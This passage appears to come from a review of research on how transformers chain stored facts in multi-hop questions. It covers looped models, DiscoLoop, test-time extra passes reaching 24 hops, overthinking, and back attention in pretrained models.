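This needs no training and no knowledge of the right bridge, since the model supplies the word. Accuracy in the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1, and accuracy in both worlds approached 100% with α around 0.5. The model must therefore already have stored the second facts where the second run could use them. This experiment isolates the form of the bridge better than the experiments on standard transformers, where a usable copy of the second fact might also be missing.

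Zhang, Wang and colleagues probably got much better results partly because of their data. Their two groups contain different facts about the same entities, so an entity such as Lennon can serve as a bridge in training even if the tested fact about him never appears in a composed fact. In the second world of Fu and colleagues, no entity ever serves as a bridge in training. Fu and colleagues also trained on only two composed facts for each single fact in the first world, compared with 7.2 for Zhang, Wang and colleagues.

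This result is consistent with Shi's experiments on pretrained models, where making the bridge resemble an input word helped little. In both cases, the bridge has to look like what the layers that perform the second lookup normally receive. In a looped model, the second lookup starts at the bottom of the block, where the model normally receives input words. Shi's models had to continue from a later layer, so the state that helped them was the one the model has at that layer after reading the entity's name.

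DiscoLoop, the architecture that Fu and colleagues built from this result, makes the correction part of the model. After each run, it adds a second vector to the hidden state at every position:

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha \odot \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\Phi(h))$$

Here $\Phi(h)$ is a blend of word vectors that the model's output layer reads from the state, and the model learns the strengths α. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect accuracy on multi-hop tasks that use symbols or synthetic language, with substantially fewer training steps than a plain looped model.

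The design falls between latent reasoning and a written chain, because part of the bridge passes through the model's vocabulary but no word appears in the text. Zhang and Chen's models went further by passing the predicted bridge on as an ordinary input word. When trained on every word, they still lost out-of-distribution accuracy late in training, so a clean bridge does not guarantee that a model will keep using it.

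### From two hops to twenty-four

If looping lets a model reuse its facts, more passes should allow longer chains. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* tests this with 200 entities, 10 relations and a looped block of four layers. Training began with single facts and two-hop questions, and added questions one hop longer whenever accuracy on unseen questions reached 95%. The early stages were the hardest. One model needed more than 1.3 million training steps to learn chains of up to four hops, but relatively few more to reach 19 hops.

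A model that ran its block eight times learned chains of up to 16 hops in training but failed on longer ones with the same eight passes. When the researchers ran the block more times at test time, without further training, the model answered questions with up to 24 hops. A model trained with six passes learned 13 hops and reached 17. Part of the difference between the two models comes from their training questions, so the researchers also trained models on the same questions of up to 12 hops. At test time, the model trained with six passes then reached 14 hops, and the one trained with eight reached 19. Standard transformers with up to 24 layers never went beyond the lengths they had learned.

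The model completes sixteen hops in eight passes, an average of two hops per pass. It can't always do this with one copy of each fact, because using two facts stored in the same layer takes two passes. It may therefore have stored some facts more than once within the block, or learned some pairs of relations as single lookups. With 200 entities and 10 relations, there are only 20,000 two-hop combinations to learn. A looped model needs only one copy of each fact if it has enough passes, but it can still store more.

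Extra passes help only up to a point. With more passes, the right answer's lead in score over its nearest competitor first grows and then shrinks, which the researchers call overthinking. The lead is smaller for longer chains, so it is easier to lose. Varying the number of passes during training slowed the decline. The researchers also let the model stop once its prediction had nearly stopped changing and it was confident enough. Checking only for change often stopped it too early.

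The results also depend on the parameters' starting values. The main experiments set certain parameters to zero so that each block initially leaves its input unchanged. With ordinary random values, five runs of the same five-pass design differed from one another. One gained nothing from extra passes, one gained steadily, and the other three gained to varying degrees but lost accuracy as the passes continued.

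In an earlier version of the experiment, the model had appeared to reach 80 hops. But when the researchers replaced states inside the model on a 60-hop question, the answer depended mainly on the last few relations. In a random world, a relation can link several entities to the same one, so chains from different starting points tend to merge. After enough hops, the final relations almost determine the answer, and the model can ignore the earlier ones. The researchers removed this shortcut by making each relation a permutation, so that no two entities lead to the same one. The 24-hop result comes from this stricter version, but its questions use only facts that could appear in composed facts during training, so it provides little evidence about chains of unfamiliar facts.

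### Supplying the fact again

Venuto and Venuto keep the standard architecture and show the model each single fact again in the position of a second hop. This may lead the model to store the fact a second time. But they measured only accuracy, so the model could instead have learned to use an existing copy in a new way.

In a world as large as that of Wang and colleagues, out-of-distribution accuracy began to rise but did not reach 100% in the number of training steps that had been enough in the small world. When identity examples, which map an entity to itself, replaced composed facts, the model failed on all unseen two-hop questions. The identity examples brought the two forms of the bridge together, but this was not enough in a world where any relation could serve as either hop.

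### Facts from pretraining

Writing out the steps is the best-supported approach for facts that a model learned in pretraining. For example, GPT-4o was far more accurate on SOCRATES when it wrote out its steps.

Back-patching also works on pretrained knowledge, but finding the right pair of layers requires knowing the answer. Back attention, which Zeping Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, gives lower layers access to what higher layers have computed at other positions. For example, if a model identifies Lennon too late at "Imagine", a lower layer at "is" could still read that result, and the model could then use a fact about his spouse stored in a layer above that one, without needing a second copy of the fact in later layers. Yu and colleagues tested back attention on four pretrained models, and Pan and colleagues describe the gains in multi-hop accuracy as substantial. Higher accuracy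 alone does not show that the models used one copy for both hops, since the extra connections could also help them find the bridge or retrieve the second fact more reliably.

The evidence for looping comes almost entirely from small models trained from scratch, including those in the Wikidata test, which learned real facts but had no general pretraining. Fu and colleagues did use DiscoLoop for ordinary language pretraining, where it had a lower training loss and better benchmark results than other looped models. Neither result shows whether it combined facts it had stored only once.

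Larger looped language models exist, but *Loop, Think, & Generalize* cites conflicting studies of one of them, the 3.5-billion-parameter Huginn. One study found little sign of latent reasoning in its hidden states, while another found differences between the states that led to right answers and those that led to wrong ones. The paper also cites larger-scale pretraining experiments in which looped models leaned more towards reasoning than standard models of the same depth but were worse at memorization. A looped model may need only one copy of each fact, but it has fewer parameters than a standard model of the same depth, so it may still have room for fewer facts.
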